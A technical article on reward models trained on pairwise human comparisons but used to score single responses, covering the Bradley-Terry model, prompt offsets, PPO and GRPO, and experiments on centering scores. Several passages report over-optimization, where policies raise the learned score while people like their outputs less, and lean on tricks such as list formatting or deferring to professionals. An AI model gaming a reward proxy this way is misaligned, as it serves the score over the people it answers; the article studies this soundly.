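# Reward models trained on comparisons and used to score single responses: the train-test mismatch

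## How comparisons become a score and the score trains a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language or image model on people's judgments of its outputs. It suits tasks such as summarizing, where nobody can write down a formula for good work but most people can recognize it. A developer collects many judgments of the form "this summary is better than that one" and trains a network, called the reward model, to predict them. The developer then uses the reward model's output as the reward for training another model, called the policy, which takes a prompt and produces a response.

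Many reward models are trained on pairs of responses but used to score single ones. Each training example holds two responses to one prompt: the preferred response, which the annotator chose, and the rejected response. In use, the model takes one response and returns one number for it. This train-test mismatch matters because a comparison carries less information than a grade. It shows which response the annotator preferred, but not whether either one is good.

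Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) carried out the whole procedure at OpenAI on Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. In one post, a 20-year-old man asks for tips for his first date ever, a cycling trip to the beach. A model trained with human feedback wrote summary A, which mentions that this is his first date, that they will cycle and that he is nervous. A model trained only to imitate human-written summaries wrote summary B, which mentions only a date with a girl he met a few days ago, the beach, and the question of what to bring. An annotator who compares two such summaries picks the one that better conveys the post to a reader who will never see the original. The team released 64,832 of these choices. The choices are noisy. On a subset of the comparisons, annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73%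 of the time.

### From comparisons to a score

A scorer is a reward model that reads one prompt and one response and returns a number, even if it learned from pairs. Stiennon and colleagues built theirs by adding a final layer to a summarizer they had already trained by imitation. This layer turns the summarizer's internal state into a number. During training, the network scores responses A and B separately, and only the loss function combines the two scores.

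The link between two scores and one choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, starts from the assumption that every response has a hidden positive strength p, and that A beats B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r gives

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

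The logistic function σ turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss for one comparison is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

Suppose the scorer gives summary A a 2 and summary B a 1. The predicted chance that an annotator picks A is 0.731. If the annotator picks A, the loss is 0.313. If the annotator picks B, which had a predicted probability of only 0.269, the loss is 1.313. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs. For this pair, it pushes the preferred summary's score up and the rejected summary's score down by equal amounts, and the push weakens as the preferred summary's lead grows (at a lead of 3, the loss is only 0.049). Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same probability and loss, so comparisons cannot be used to detect a prompt offset, a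 number added to all scores on one prompt.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied the same model to short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. They likened the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. They also assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, because people still make mistakes when one clip is clearly better, and the original formula doesn't account for this.

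Annotators can also rank more than two responses at once. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, annotators ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. When the developers shuffled all these pairs into one data set, the reward model overfit in a single pass over the data. Keeping all the pairs from a prompt in the same training step prevented the overfitting. It also took less computation, because the network processed each response only once.

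Because shifting the scores does not change the loss, developers have to choose where zero lies. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0, and the InstructGPT developers did the same with their annotators' demonstrations. A single constant for the whole data set does not set the zero point for any particular post, so a score of 2 does not necessarily mean that a response is better than a typical human answer to that post.

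On news articles, which were absent from its training data, the larger scorer of Stiennon and colleagues agreed with annotators' choices 66.5% of the time, while annotators agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a reference summary, the scorer ranked the original above the altered version 97.2% of the time. It was also biased towards longer summaries. Where an annotator had improved a summary by shortening it, the scorer gave the better version the higher score in 62.6% of cases, while human evaluators preferred that version in 76.4%. All of these results compare two summaries of the same text, so they are evidence about score differences and don't test what a single score means.

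### From a score to a policy

The policy in the summary example starts as a copy of the summarizer trained by imitation. It receives a post and writes one summary, and the scorer returns a reward for the whole text, with no rejected summary to compare it against. A reinforcement learning algorithm then changes the policy's parameters to make high-reward summaries more likely.

The size and direction of each change depend on the advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline. A positive advantage makes the sampled response more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The baseline is chosen independently of the response being scored, and might be the reward the policy usually earns on that prompt. If summary A scores 2, the update makes A more likely when the baseline is 1.5 and less likely when it is 3. Lambert shows that a baseline that depends only on the prompt leaves the expected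 update unchanged. Such a baseline reduces the variance of the updates, which is how much they differ from one sample to the next.

Algorithms differ mainly in where the baseline comes from and how they limit each step. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) learns its baseline with a value function, a network that predicts the reward still to come from any point in the response. Stiennon and colleagues used a value function the same size as the policy and initialized it from the reward model. PPO takes several steps on one batch of responses, and for each response it tracks the ratio of the policy's current probability of producing it to the probability when it was sampled. Once this ratio leaves a narrow band around 1, moving it further in that direction doesn't increase the training objective.

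Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the value function. It samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline. If four summaries of the beach post score 3, 2, 2 and 1, the mean is 2, so their advantages are +1, 0, 0 and −1. The usual version then divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Both algorithms commonly come with a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's output probabilities away from those of the starting model. In the summary work the full reward was

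R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[π(y given x) / π₀(y given x)],

where x is the post, y the summary, π the policy, π₀ the starting model and β the strength of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the term. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of summary, and it keeps the summaries close to those the reward model saw in training. When they weakened the penalty far enough, the learned score kept rising while annotators liked the summaries less and less, a condition known as over-optimization. With a sensible penalty the method worked well. Annotators preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had learned by imitation alone.

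A scorer can also improve output without any change to the policy. In best-of-n, the developer samples n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *PaTaRM*, did this with n = 8, using a small language model to generate responses and a Bradley-Terry scorer to choose among them. The kept response obeyed checkable instructions on 76.5% of prompts, compared with 66.5% for a random pick. On open-ended requests, where another language model judged the answers against those of a competitor, the win rate rose only from 14.2% to 14.7%. Best-of-n requires fairly little of the scorer, which only has to rank responses to the same prompt. A rule such as "keep every summary that scores above 1" also requires scores to be comparable across prompts, because it treats a 1 on one post as equal to a 1 on another.

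### Two models under one name

The phrase "pairwise reward model" is used for two different things, which causes much confusion. One is the scorer just described, which reads a prompt and a single response and is pairwise only in its training data. The other is a comparator, which takes a pair as input: it reads two responses to one prompt and returns the probability that the first is better. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) compares the two designs, training the comparator on both orders of every pair. In its experiments, which used a small model to label preference data, the comparator led to worse results than the scorer, though this is one design in one setting.

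Many comparators today are general language models given instructions. Lambert reprints a widely used prompt that contains a question, two assistants' answers, and instructions to return a verdict of A, B or tie and not to favor an answer because of its position. The judge returns a verdict instead of the probability a trained comparator would return, but it still needs two answers to compare.

The mismatch takes different forms in scorers and comparators. A scorer rates a single response, but it learned by contrasting chosen responses with rejected ones, and there is no rejected response when the developer uses the score. A comparator still needs a second response, which someone has to supply. The policy doesn't see that response when it writes its summary, because its only input is the post. Summary A might win with probability 0.9 against a careless summary and 0.4 against an excellent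 one, so its reward depends on which summary it is compared with.

Jian and colleagues use the term "training-inference mismatch" only for comparators. They point out that a comparator cannot evaluate a response on its own, and that turning its verdicts into rewards for single responses introduces approximation errors and makes training less stable. They say that scorers can evaluate single responses. A scorer does take one response at a time, but that does not guarantee that a given score means the same thing for different prompts.

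### Why developers collect comparisons

An alternative to comparisons is to have annotators rate each response from 1 to 5 and train on the ratings. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because they found that people compared clips much more consistently than they scored them. Comparing was also quick, at 3 to 5 seconds per pair. To remove human error, they then tested both methods with comparisons and scores computed from the task's true reward. On the simulated robots, comparisons worked much better than scores, probably because the scale of the rewards varied so much. On the Atari games, neither was consistently better.

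*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test of the human side. Fifteen experts, five for each of three categories, both rated and compared the same 150 Chinese paintings. Agreement on the resulting rankings, measured by Kendall's W (where 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The experts made far more comparisons than ratings, but agreement was still higher for comparisons when the researchers equalized the number of judgments. Some experts are stricter than others on a 1-to-5 scale, and comparisons remove that source of disagreement.

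AI judges show a similar pattern, at least for some qualities. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), two judge models evaluated six candidate responses in each of 300 situations. On the traits of main interest, the two judges' results correlated at .71 when they compared responses directly and at .36 when they scored each response separately. By the paper's estimate, separate scoring would need about seven judge calls per candidate to match the reliability of comparisons using 1.6 calls per candidate. The judges' separate scores agreed more on overall quality, with a correlation of .59 among responses from one policy, so the case for comparisons depends on what the judge is assessing.

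Comparisons also have weaknesses. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) notes that they can magnify small, often unimportant differences in tone or style. They can also be cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce. Lambert adds that the preferred response is often not correct, only better than the alternative. Comparisons also lack an absolute scale. Zhao and colleagues had experts compare paintings only within a category, and the resulting scores had arbitrary units that could not be used to compare a landscape with a figure painting. The summary researchers went back to ratings to measure the absolute quality of their summaries. Annotators gave 7 out of 7 to 45% of the larger policy's summaries, compared with 23% of the human-written ones.

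The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes from the mathematics that a reward model trained on comparisons is "not an absolute measurement device". Yet developers use its scores for single responses whenever they train a policy with PPO or filter data with a cutoff, and the summary example shows that this can work. Anyone who builds or judges such a pipeline therefore needs to know when a score can be interpreted without comparing it to another score.

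## What comparisons determine about a score and what they leave open

A comparison between two responses to one prompt carries information about the gap between their scores, and none about where the two scores lie. The proof takes one line. Let C(x) be any function of the prompt x, and let a second scorer return r(x, y) + C(x) wherever the first returns r(x, y). For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the gap under the second scorer is

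[r(x, y⁺) + C(x)] − [r(x, y⁻) + C(x)] = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻).

The comparison loss depends only on the gap between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Two scorers that differ only by a prompt offset C(x), which can take a different value on every prompt, therefore have the same loss on every pair. Collecting more pairs cannot determine C(x), because it cancels in those too. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that only differences between rewards can be interpreted as log-odds of winning.

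Conversely, if two scorers give the same win probability for every pair of responses to a prompt, they must give the same gaps, because the logistic function never takes the same value twice. Their scores on that prompt then differ by a single constant. Comparisons can therefore determine the scores on a prompt except for that constant, provided they link all the responses. If annotators compare the first response only with the second and the third only with the fourth, each pair has its own free constant.

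*Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026), a statistical survey, describes the model as identifiable "only up to an additive constant". This matters little in a sports league, where the schedule links every team and one constant covers them all. A preference data set is more like thousands of small leagues with no matches between them, so each can have its own constant. *ResponseRank* (2025), which proposes a method for learning preference strength, notes that scores can be meaningfully compared only between items or features connected by similar training comparisons.

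The table shows the scores that two scorers give to two responses on each of two prompts. The second scorer's scores are the same as the first's, except that both responses to prompt B score 3 points higher.

| Response | First scorer | Second scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, preferred | 2 | 2 |
| Prompt A, rejected | 1 | 1 |
| Prompt B, preferred | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Prompt B, rejected | −0.5 | 2.5 |

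Every gap is 1 under both scorers, so they predict the same win probabilities and have the same loss on each pair. Best-of-n also makes the same choices under both. But the first scorer places both A responses above both B responses, and the second does the reverse. A filter that keeps everything above 1.5 retains one response under the first scorer and three under the second. The average score for the same responses is 0.75 under the first scorer and 2.25 under the second.

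### What settles the offset

A trained scorer does return a definite number for each response, so something has to fix the offset. The network's shared weights and their starting values do this. In a typical scorer, the final layer multiplies each component of the network's internal state by a weight, adds up the results, and may add a constant. For one pair, the training push on these weights is proportional to the difference between the internal states for the two responses. The constant cancels, so the comparison loss never moves it from its initial value. The same goes for any component that reflects only the prompt, such as a signal that the question concerns tax law. It has the same value for both responses, so its weight also stays where initialization put it. (Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, would shrink it towards zero, but this isn't evidence about quality either.)

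Other components vary both within and between prompts. Suppose annotators tend to choose the more polite of two answers, so training increases the weight on politeness. That weight also raises scores on prompts that usually get polite answers, so condolence letters score above tax advice. No annotator compared the two, so the comparisons don't show whether the letters are better. Training also changes the deeper layers, and a change that separates the scores of responses to one prompt can also shift the scores on other prompts. Two runs that start from different random weights can therefore match on almost every gap and still have different offsets.

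### How much a gap means

Solving the Bradley-Terry formula for the gap gives

r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) = ln[p / (1 − p)],

where p is the probability that y⁺ wins. A response that wins 9 times in 10 leads by ln 9 = 2.20. At 99 wins in 100 the lead is 4.60, and at 999 in 1,000 it is 6.91. If a response always wins, no finite gap fits, because the loss keeps falling as the gap widens and never reaches a minimum. *ResponseRank* gives the classical condition for finite scores, which is that a chain of wins must lead from every item to every other. An unbeaten item breaks the chain.

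Preference data often come close to this case. Annotators usually judge a given pair only once, so the preferred response has won every comparison between the two. If each response had its own freely adjustable score, training would push the gap in every pair towards infinity. Real gaps stay finite because the network uses the same weights for many pairs, some with conflicting labels, and because developers eventually stop training. The size of a gap therefore depends partly on how long and how hard the developer trained the scorer.

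Large gaps are also the hardest to estimate. Mistaking a win probability of 0.50 for 0.51 changes the gap by 0.04, while mistaking 0.98 for 0.99 changes it by 0.70. A gap also measures how reliably annotators pick the winner, not how much better the winner is. If two answers differ only by a spelling mistake that everyone notices, the gap is very large even though one answer is only slightly better.

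All of this assumes that annotators' noise is logistic. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes a model in which each response has a fixed true value, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the annotator chooses the response with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, this gives the Bradley-Terry model. If it follows a Gaussian distribution, this gives Thurstone's older model, in which the win probability is the Gaussian cumulative distribution function of the gap between the two true values.

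The two models order responses the same way but space them differently. Going from a 90% to a 99.9% win rate multiplies the gap by 3.14 in the Bradley-Terry model and by 2.41 in Thurstone's. They also make different predictions about chains. If one response beats a second 90% of the time, and the second beats a third 90% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that the first beats the third 98.8% of the time, and Thurstone's predicts 99.5%. To tell these apart from that pair alone, a developer would need on the order of a thousand judgments of it. (If the third response tends to beat the first, the preferences are cyclic and neither model fits.)

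Noise that differs between prompts is more harmful. Suppose the win probability is σ(k·d), where d is the true difference in quality and k is the annotators' reliability on that prompt. Comparisons determine only the product k·d, so a true difference of 1 appears as a score gap of 3 where k = 3 and a gap of 0.5 where k = 0.5. When Sun and colleagues simulated annotators with this formula, values of k from 10 down to 0.5 produced error rates from 5% to 38%, a range they consider realistic for people. Scores are therefore stretched on prompts that are easy to judge and compressed on difficult ones. Careless annotation has a similar effect. If annotators answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, even a flawless response wins at most 95% of its comparisons, and a reward model trained without accounting for this will learn gaps no larger than ln 19 ≈ 2.94. So prompts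 can differ in the unit of their scores as well as in the zero point, and removing the offset would not make the scores comparable.

### How the rejected responses shape the score

A scorer can learn only from differences between the responses being compared. If preferred responses are usually longer, training increases the weight on length, whether or not length makes a response good. Training does not change the weight on a feature that both responses share, however important that feature is. If nearly every response in the data is truthful, the scorer learns little about truthfulness and may give a high score to a fluent but false response.

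Length is the best-documented case. Singhal (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, examined RLHF in three settings, including dialogue and answering questions from web sources. Rewards rose during training mainly because responses grew longer, and a reward based only on length reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over models trained by imitation. Singhal tested a range of countermeasures and traced the problem mainly to the reward models, which pick up length biases from the preference data. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) scored 4,000 outputs with a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogue data and also found that scores correlated strongly with length.

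Not every data set has such an obvious imbalance. In the data set analyzed in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), preferred responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and length alone could not separate them. But authorship can reveal which response was preferred just as well as length can. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes a set of 5,386 pairs in which experts wrote the preferred response in 91% of cases, while the rejected responses came from several language models. This design grounds the preferences in expert judgment, but a scorer could predict most of the labels by recognizing expert prose. That skill would be of little use for ranking a policy's outputs, since an expert wrote none of them.

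Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, tested how the choice of response pairs affects a scorer. They trained five scorers with the same loss and with labels from the same high-quality reward model, which stood in for human judgment, so only the source of the responses differed. One scorer was trained only on pairs from the policy it would later train, another only on pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference data set, and the other three on mixtures. The all-policy scorer correctly ordered 66.0% of pairs from the policy and 63.0% of UltraFeedback pairs, while the all-UltraFeedback scorer correctly ordered 58.7% and 76.2%. The choice of pairs also affected the spread of scores. With all scorers on a common scale, the variance of scores among the policy's responses to a prompt was 0.630 for the all-policy scorer and 0.314 for the all-UltraFeedback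 scorer.

Anyone collecting comparisons must also choose how far apart in quality the two responses should be. Annotators often mislabel pairs of nearly equal quality. In a worked example by Sun and colleagues, annotators label 67.5% of pairs correctly when the squared product of their reliability and the spread of quality is 1, and 84.3% when it is 10. In their experiments, scorers trained on two middling responses out of ten often failed to learn anything useful, while pairs made of the best and the worst response worked much better. Randomly drawn pairs resembled the middling ones. But if pairs are very easy, a scorer can rank them correctly using crude features such as fluency, without learning what distinguishes a good answer from an excellent one.

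Developers can correct a bias they already know about. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) uses a small separate model to fit the relation between length and reward, without assuming it is linear, and reports better results from both best-of-n and direct training on preferences. However, this corrects only for length, and developers would have to suspect any other bias before they could correct for it.

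### Why sparse comparisons can be enough

Scorers work surprisingly well, given how little each comparison reveals. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts them with public leaderboards that rank chatbots by the Bradley-Terry model. One leaderboard compared 130 chatbots more than 1.7 million times, so each took part in over 26,000 matches on average. To estimate N separate scores from random comparisons, the number of comparisons must grow at least as fast as N log N. Preference data for N responses typically contain only N/2 comparisons, because each response appears in just one.

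A scorer learns one function from features of the prompt and response to a number, rather than a separate score for each response, and every comparison helps to fit that function. Statisticians did this for the Bradley-Terry model as early as 1973, using scores that were weighted sums of features. Fitting the model is then ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two sets of features, and the fitted function can score a response that nobody has compared. Sun and colleagues extend the theory to neural networks. They prove that the predicted win probabilities approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate, if the true reward varies smoothly with the features, extreme win probabilities are rare, and training comes close enough to the best fit. The score differences then approach the true differences over most of the feature space.

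They summarize the result as convergence to the true reward up to an additive constant, which overstates it for ordinary preference data. The theorem concerns pairs drawn in the same way as the training comparisons, and its notation allows the two responses to answer different prompts. If annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, C(x) cancels as before, and the result leaves a separate constant undetermined for each prompt. The theorem also does not cover responses unlike any in the data.

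Sun and colleagues argue for comparing responses across prompts, which would fix the prompts' offsets relative to one another. In their experiments, training on 40,000 such comparisons produced better scorers than training on 40,000 comparisons within prompts, especially when responses to the same prompt were alike. But the preference labels came from open-source reward models, which can score any response to any prompt, whereas a human annotator would have to decide whether a decent poem is better than a decent answer to a tax question. If those reward models were trained on comparisons within prompts, their labels across prompts would also depend on offsets that the data did not determine.

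### Is the correct order enough?

Sun and colleagues also argue that a scorer only has to put responses in the right order, because its purpose is to find better ones. Any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward would then do, and using one "won't affect optimization results". If they are right, much of the trouble with gaps would be irrelevant. But their definition of the right order covers any two prompt-response pairs, including pairs from different prompts, so it requires more than comparisons within prompts can provide.

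On this basis they propose a simpler scorer, an ordinary classifier that takes each response separately and predicts whether it won its comparison. The predicted log-odds of winning are the score. Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, the classifier's loss changes when a constant is added to all of a prompt's scores. For the two prompts in the table, with the gap held at 1, it is lowest when the scores on each prompt are 0.5 and −0.5. But zero is then the midpoint between the two responses the annotator happened to see, so it still doesn't indicate absolute quality. Across more than 12,000 runs, the classifiers generally matched or beat Bradley-Terry scorers, but the Bradley-Terry scorers did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong.

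All of these runs used best-of-n, where the claim is true because the highest-scoring of n responses to a prompt remains the highest after any increasing transformation of the scores, even a different one for each prompt. Razin and colleagues prove that a scorer with perfect accuracy is always optimal for best-of-n. Sun and colleagues chose best-of-n partly because running PPO for every configuration would have taken too much compute, so their experiments don't show whether order is enough for training a policy.

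It isn't, at least when the policy maximizes an average score under a KL penalty of strength β. The ideal solution to that problem is

π*(y given x) = π₀(y given x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where π₀ is the starting model and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. A prompt offset multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, exp(C(x)/β), and cancels (although a real PPO run, which only approximates this solution, can still be sensitive to it). A transformation that stretches some gaps and squeezes others does not cancel. Without the penalty, an unrestricted policy would put all its probability on the top response and only the order would matter. The penalty forces a trade-off between reward and distance from the starting model, and the terms of that trade-off depend on the size of the gaps.

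In an example from Wang and colleagues, two responses beat a fixed reference response with probabilities 0.99 and 0.999. A reader who finds the reference good would hardly notice the difference between them. Yet their Bradley-Terry scores differ by 2.31, so with β = 1 the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the second response over the first by about ten. If the starting model produced both equally often, the split becomes 91 to 9. Using the logarithm of the probability of beating the reference as the score keeps the same order but changes the odds by a factor of only 1.01, so the split stays close to even.

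They tested the transformation with PPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. At every distance from the starting model, policies trained on the transformed scores beat those trained on the raw scores, according to both a larger reward model and a prompted language model. The policies trained on transformed scores also relied less on tricks such as formatting answers as lists or telling the user to consult a professional. Although the judges were models rather than people, the two sets of scores clearly produced different policies despite ranking responses to each prompt identically. Subtracting the reference score alone made no difference, as expected, because C(x) cancels. Applying the logarithm without a reference made the results worse, because the effect of a nonlinear transformation depends on the score's zero point, which is arbitrary.

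The gaps between scores also affect how fast a policy learns. Razin and colleagues compressed the scores of their stand-in for human judgment without changing their order, which left accuracy at 100% but reduced the variance to 0.111. A policy trained on this scorer improved much more slowly in true reward than policies trained on scorers that correctly ordered only about 60% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses. They prove a lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement that is proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises the bound tenfold. Accuracy still matters in longer runs, where the less accurate scorers are more prone to over-optimization.

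Even best-of-n needs more than the order of the scores once a developer adds two scores together. In another of Wang and colleagues' examples, one response beats the reference with probability 0.9 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while a second beats it with probability 0.45 on helpfulness and 0.99 on harmlessness. Their Bradley-Terry scores have equal sums, so best-of-n on the sum cannot choose between them, even though the second response will probably lose to the reference on helpfulness. With the logarithmic transformation, the first response has the higher sum. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) also objects to plain sums because several slightly positive scores can offset one that is unacceptably low.

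A developer who trusts only the order of the scores can discard the gaps between them before training. *InfAlign* (2024) replaces each score with its rank, from 0 to 1, among the starting model's responses to the same prompt. Adding an offset to the scores or applying an increasing transformation doesn't change these ranks. But every prompt then receives the same spread of rewards, even if all the responses to it are about equally good.

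## Testing whether scores mean the same thing on different prompts

Comparisons within prompts do not determine the prompt offset, but a trained scorer's offset may still track quality. What the network learned from tax questions could correctly raise the scores of good answers to a legal question. It could just as well raise the scores of all answers to short questions. Testing which has happened requires labels on single responses, such as ratings. The test is needed only if the planned use depends on the offset.

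### Which uses depend on the offset

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) studies reward models as filters for data sets and lists how adding a constant to all scores on one prompt affects common uses. The table follows that list and adds more cases, including uses that combine two scorers.

| Use of the scores | Effect of a prompt offset |
|---|---|
| Picking the better of two responses to one prompt | None |
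| Best-of-n | None |
| Comparing two policies' average scores on the same prompts | None, because it cancels |
| Comparing two policies' average scores on different prompts | Can change the ranking |
| Keeping the top 30% of a data set | Changes which responses stay |
| Keeping everything above one threshold | Changes how many stay and how good they are |
| Adding two scorers' scores to choose within a prompt | None, but a difference in units matters |
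| Adding two scorers' scores to choose across prompts | Both offsets affect the choice |
| Taking the lower of two scorers' scores | Can change the choice even within a prompt |

Taking the lower of two scorers' scores, as in the last row, lets one scorer's offset on a prompt change which response wins. This is easy to overlook because taking the lower score seems cautious. Suppose one scorer gives two responses 2 and 1, and another gives them 0 and 1. The lower scores are 0 and 1, so the second response wins. If the other scorer's offset on this prompt were 5 points higher, it would give them 5 and 6. The lower scores would then be 2 and 1, and the first response would win.

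A developer can check whether a long pipeline's decisions depend on the per-prompt offsets in its scores by drawing one random number per prompt, adding it to every score on that prompt, rerunning the pipeline and counting the decisions that change. A sensible size for these numbers is the typical score gap between two responses to the same prompt. If no decisions change over several draws, the offset is very unlikely to matter. If some do change, the offset matters, but the check doesn't show whether the original offsets were right.

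### A filtering example

Suppose a developer has three responses to each of two prompts and wants to keep the best two of the six. Centering means subtracting a prompt's average score from each score on that prompt.

| Response | Raw score | Centered score | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, first | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Prompt A, second | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Prompt A, third | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Prompt B, first | 4.5 | 1 | 3 |
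| Prompt B, second | 3.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Prompt B, third | 2.5 | −1 | 1 |

The scorer ranks the responses to each prompt perfectly, but the two highest raw scores both belong to responses to prompt B, and those two responses have a mean rating of 2.5. After centering, the two highest scores belong to the best response to each prompt, and the mean rating is 4.0. Choosing the first two responses to prompt A would give the highest possible mean rating, 4.5.

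If all of prompt B's scores are lowered by less than 1.5 points, the selection stays the same. Lowering them by between 1.5 and 3.5 points selects one response from each prompt, and lowering them by more than 3.5 gives the best choice. Centering each prompt's scores lowers B's by 2.5 points relative to A's, so it selects one response from each. It makes the two prompts' average scores equal, even though people rated the responses to prompt A higher on average (3.67 against 2.00).

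Centering therefore removes false differences between prompts, but it cannot recover true differences that the scores missed, and it erases true differences that the scores captured. If the responses to prompt A had received 4.5, 3.5 and 2.5, and those to prompt B 2, 1 and 0, choosing by raw score would have been best, and centering would have lowered the mean rating from 4.5 to 4.0. Only testing can show which of these cases a real scorer resembles.

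### Comparing the offsets with human ratings

The variance of a set of scores splits into a between-prompt part, from differences in the prompts' average scores, and a within-prompt part, from differences among responses to the same prompt. In the example these are 1.56 and 0.67, so 70% of the variance lies between prompts, compared with 38% for the human ratings. A scorer with a much larger between-prompt share than the ratings separates prompts more than people do, but not necessarily in the right direction. Swapping the two prompts' average scores leaves the share at 70% but turns the worst of the three selections into the best.

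With few responses per prompt, this calculation gives too high a share. With two responses per prompt, the share comes out near 0.5 even when prompts do not differ, because an average of two noisy numbers is itself noisy. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski correct for this by using the intraclass correlation, which they applied to HelpSteer and HelpSteer2, two public data sets in which people rated responses for helpfulness. On HelpSteer2, six scorers with 7 to 8 billion parameters had shares of 0.34 to 0.64, while the human share was −0.01, or practically zero. On HelpSteer, eighteen scorers had shares of 0.45 to 0.65, against 0.26 for people. Only one person rated each HelpSteer response, which makes the ratings noisier and lowers the human share. Corrected for this noise, the human share is between 0.32 and 0.55, depending on how reliable the raters were, so the scorers' shares on HelpSteer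 may be only slightly higher than the human share.

Some score differences between prompts clearly do not reflect differences in response quality. All the released scorers gave lower average scores to responses on the longer half of the single-turn HelpSteer2 prompts than on the shorter half, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations. The human ratings of the two halves were not clearly different.

The researchers also replaced every prompt with a fixed instruction such as "Please respond." and scored the same responses again. The scores still clustered by original prompt, presumably because responses to one prompt share a topic, length and format. But across HelpSteer prompts, the correlation between average score and average human rating was 0.40 to 0.58 with the original prompts and −0.03 to 0.15 with the fixed instruction. The part of the offset that agreed with human ratings therefore depended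 on the scorer seeing the actual prompt.

That correlation tests the offsets directly because it compares each prompt's average score with its average human rating. But if both averages come from the same few responses, a scorer that gives better responses higher scores will produce a correlation even when prompts do not differ. On HelpSteer2, with two responses per prompt, the correlation was 0.36 to 0.55 for the six scorers, but it fell to within 0.08 of zero when the score came from one response and the rating from the other. On HelpSteer, splitting each prompt's responses this way gave 0.22 to 0.31. Human ratings of the two halves correlated with each other at only 0.38, so the scorers' prompt averages carried a good part of the information available from so few ratings.

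### Centering real scorers

The decisive test is to use the scores to make the decision they are meant for and measure the result. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski propose a protocol in which the developer scores a pool of responses, keeps a fixed fraction with the highest scores, and calculates the mean human rating of those kept. The developer reports accuracy within prompts separately. To get a confidence interval, the developer resamples the prompts many times and repeats the selection each time.

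Their main pool held 378 HelpSteer prompts with four responses each, rated from 0 to 4. They kept the 30% of responses with the highest reward model scores, or 454 responses, and compared selection by raw scores with selection by centered ones. A random selection would have an average rating of 2.83, and selecting by the ratings themselves would give 3.73. To center the scores, they used twelve separately generated reference responses per prompt, six from each of two small language models, and subtracted the references' mean score from every score on that prompt. Subtracting the same number from every score on a prompt doesn't change how its responses rank.

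| Scorer | Training labels | Mean rating, raw scores | Change after centering | Selection replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Comparisons | 3.27 | −0.33 | 50% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Comparisons | 3.24 | −0.26 | 50% |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | Comparisons | 3.20 | −0.15 | 38% |
| ArmoRM-8B | Ratings | 3.33 | −0.13 | 28% |
| URM-8B | Ratings | 3.28 | −0.15 | 31% |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | Ratings | 3.31 | −0.07 | 23% |

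Centering lowered the mean rating of the selected responses for all six scorers, and every 95% interval for the change was below zero. The change equals the fraction of the selection replaced, multiplied by the difference in mean rating between the responses that entered and those that left. For the first scorer in the table, centering replaced half of the selection. The responses that entered averaged 2.65 and those that left averaged 3.31, so the mean rating of the selection fell by 0.33. This scorer lost about three quarters of its advantage over random selection. The loss appeared at every retention level from 10% to 70%. Centering moved places in the selection away from prompts with good responses, taking 29 to 102 from the best-rated third of prompts and giving 28 to 91 to the worst-rated third.

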